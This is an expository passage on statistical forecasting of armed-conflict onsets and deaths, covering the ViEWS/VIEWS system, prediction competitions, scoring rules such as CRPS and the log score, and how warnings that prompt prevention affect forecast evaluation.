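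The forecasts that ViEWS published from July 2018 to December 2019 were about as accurate as expected from tests on 2015 to 2017. This is good evidence that the original tests measured the system's accuracy fairly. It is weaker evidence about how well the system forecasts onsets, because the system was mostly forecasting whether there would be violence in a month, and 18 months in one continent contain few new wars.

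Continuing wars still dominate the VIEWS forecasts. PRIO reports that the forecast for 2026 predicted the highest death tolls in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, none of which was at peace when the forecast came out.

### Two prediction competitions

The ViEWS team has also invited other researchers to compete on a common forecasting task. In the first competition, they had to forecast the change in the number of deaths, so models got no credit just for identifying an ongoing war. PRIO acknowledges that even sophisticated models failed to anticipate when tensions would intensify or violence would spread to a new region. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most entries scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, and were particularly weak at predicting outbreaks in peaceful places.

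For the second competition, 13 teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast the number of deaths in state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. Some teams made forecasts for countries, others for squares of Africa and the Middle East about 55 kilometres wide, and a few for both.

Each team had to supply a probability distribution, normally as 1,000 draws, instead of a single number. Hegre and colleagues explain that an average can hide a small risk of catastrophe. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first describes a country that might be about to collapse.

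The main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast chance of at most x deaths, and y is the actual number, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, the score is just the size of the error.

Suppose a country at peace has a 5% chance of a new conflict that kills 25 people next month. A forecast of certain peace scores 0 if peace holds and 25 if it does not, for an average of 1.25. A forecast that correctly states the 5% risk scores 0.06 if peace holds and 22.6 if it does not, for an average of 1.19, which is only slightly better.

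This difference almost disappears in the average over all countries. With about 190 countries, a year has roughly 2,300 country-months. A model that perfectly predicted ten onsets, each with 25 deaths in its first month, would improve the yearly CRPS by about 0.11 compared with a forecast of no deaths. The organisers' simple benchmarks had average scores of around 50 or more over 2018 to 2023.

| Benchmark forecast for countries | CRPS | Log score |
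|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 1.59 |
| The last known month repeats itself | 158.16 | 1.14 |
| Any of the country's last 12 months | 49.36 | 0.65 |
| Any month in any country over the past 20 years | 56.17 | 1.14 |

The best benchmark bases each country's forecast on its last 12 months, so it assigns zero probability to an outbreak in a country that has just had a year of peace. Simply forecasting peace in every country is only 15% worse.

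A few large wars mostly determine the CRPS. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, which uses VIEWS as its benchmark, reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025. A 10% error in forecasting that total is as large as the error from missing 19 new wars that each kill 25 people a month throughout the year.

The competition's second measure, the log score, is much better suited to onsets. It is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. The organisers group death counts into ranges, with zero in its own range, and add one imaginary draw to each range so that no penalty is infinite. If a new conflict kills 25 people, a forecast of certain peace scores 6.9, and one that gave a 5% chance to the right range scores 3.0. The difference would be the same for 2,500 deaths, so Ukraine's higher death toll can't make it outweigh a small country.

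The third measure, the interval score, rewards narrow 90% intervals that contain the actual number. It does not measure most onset risk, because when the chance of an outbreak is below 5%, the correct interval runs from zero to zero, which is also what a forecaster who saw no danger would give.

### Recent results

Hegre and colleagues planned to carry out a full comparison of the entries in autumn 2025, after the forecast year had ended. Individual teams have reported on their own models. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) first estimate whether a square will have any deaths, and then how many it will have if there are any. Their models almost always beat the benchmarks on all three measures, but by tiny margins, because fewer than 0.4% of the monthly observations in their training data had any deaths.

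They used simulated data to check whether such margins matter, and concluded that small differences in score probably reflect sizeable differences in quality. When they ranked the models country by country, the simple benchmarks had an advantage in countries without violence, and their own models were clearly better in years when a country had some. The comparison for years with violence includes new conflicts, but a forecaster can't know in advance which countries will have violence.

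Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, reports that a neural network using only past violence had better results than ViEWS for small areas. The test covered 2016 to 2018 but was run years later, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand.

In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) argue that such simple inputs succeed because recent deaths contain most of what anyone can know about the next month. In their account, violence produces more violence through retaliation and repression, and armed groups need time to regroup between attacks. They forecast monthly deaths from 2018 to 2024 with three random forests.

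| Inputs | Average error (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Recent deaths | 0.572 |
| Recent deaths and structural predictors | 0.571 |
| Mainly structural predictors | 0.742 |

Adding income, population, ethnic diversity and regime type to recent deaths barely improved the forecasts. But the test covers only about 50 countries, each with at least 50 months of deadly violence. Chadefaux and Schincariol state that their findings may not apply to onsets in peaceful countries, where recent deaths are zero and so don't help to predict onsets. Their result helps to explain why the competitions' benchmarks are hard to beat, and why beating them is only weak evidence that a model can predict onsets.

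### When a warning prevents the event

All these scores assume that forecasts don't affect what happens. If a government heeds a warning and prevents a war, the warning counts as a false alarm. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on forecasts that influence what they forecast, calls such a prediction self-negating. A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the event it forecasts.

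Chadefaux and Schincariol describe how both could happen in a conflict. Rebels may move away from an area that a forecast has marked as dangerous. A state that expects unrest may use force against it and so provoke it. Aid agencies that concentrate on a forecast hotspot may attract resentment there. They argue that forecasts based only on recent violence are less exposed to these reactions, partly because recent deaths are harder to manipulate than official statistics and partly because such forecasts suggest no particular remedy. The second reason implies that people will also find these forecasts less useful. They accept that armed groups could hide or stage violence if they knew that it would trigger an intervention. They do not measure any of these effects.

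We can still calculate how prevention would change a model's scores by assuming that governments respond to every warning from the yearly model described at the start. Per 10,000 country-years, that model gives 2,114 warnings, 152 of which are followed by an onset, and misses another 38 onsets.

| Share of warned onsets prevented | Onsets after a warning | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 80% | 7.2% |
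| 25% | 114 | 75% | 5.4% |
| 70% | 46 | 55% | 2.2% |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 25% is the success rate that Mueller and Rauh assume for prevention. The more optimistic 70% comes from calculations, mentioned by Nygård and colleagues, that peacekeepers in every major war would have prevented 70% of those wars. In the last row, every predicted war is prevented, which gives the warning system the worst possible score.

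Prevention almost certainly doesn't explain the decline of the Task Force's model. It removes onsets from the top fifth but doesn't add any elsewhere, and the number elsewhere rose from 3 to 11. To keep its recall of 85.7% with 11 misses, the model would have needed 66 onsets in the top fifth. Only 6 occurred, so governments would have had to prevent 60 in ten years without anyone noticing.

The effect on ViEWS is probably small as well. Hegre and colleagues say that the United Nations and several governments consult such forecasts, but that the realistic use is to reduce the harm from a conflict. If food and tents are sent to a region before a war that was forecast, the forecast still counts as correct when the war begins.

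If responses to forecasts become stronger, calibration will also get harder to interpret. Suppose that a country's risk is 12% if nobody issues a forecast, and that each percentage point of published risk prompts enough action to cut the true risk by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 12% then lowers the risk to 6%. If the forecaster publishes 6% next time, the risk will be 9%. Repeating the process leads to 8%, the only forecast that matches the risk it produces. An equilibrium of this general kind is a key element of the framework in *Performative Prediction*. A forecast of 8% would be perfectly calibrated here, but it would understate by a third the 12% risk the country would face if nobody acted.

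Because governments may act on a warning, forecasters could publish two probabilities, one assuming that governments act and one assuming that they do not. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues that every policy recommendation is a prediction because it contains a claim about future consequences. A recommendation to send mediators, for example, implies that the two probabilities differ. If forecasters also kept a dated record of who responded to which warning, readers could check the probability that applied. The other probability would remain untested, and comparing countries that received help with those that did not would be misleading, because help tends to go to the worst cases.

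A fixed cut point would allow a fairer comparison. If a government acts whenever the monthly risk exceeds 4%, countries just above that line should be almost identical to those just below it, apart from the response. But because onsets are rare, researchers would need about 5,300 country-months on each side of the line to detect a fall in risk from 4% to 3% with reasonable reliability, and only a few countries are near the line in any month. They could get answers sooner by studying more common outcomes, such as a rise in protest deaths or a failed coup, but they would learn less about wars.

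Mueller and Rauh judge a forecasting policy by the total cost of conflict and intervention, not by whether each warning was right or wrong, so a prevented war counts as a saving. This is the right quantity for a government to care about, but the result depends on the assumed success rate of intervention, which has to come from another source.

Onsets are easier to interpret in countries that received no warning, because nobody there was acting on a forecast of trouble. If a model's warnings are informative, onsets should be rare in those countries, however well governments respond to warnings elsewhere. Forecasters who expect people to act on their warnings should therefore report the onset rate among countries that received none, alongside precision and recall.
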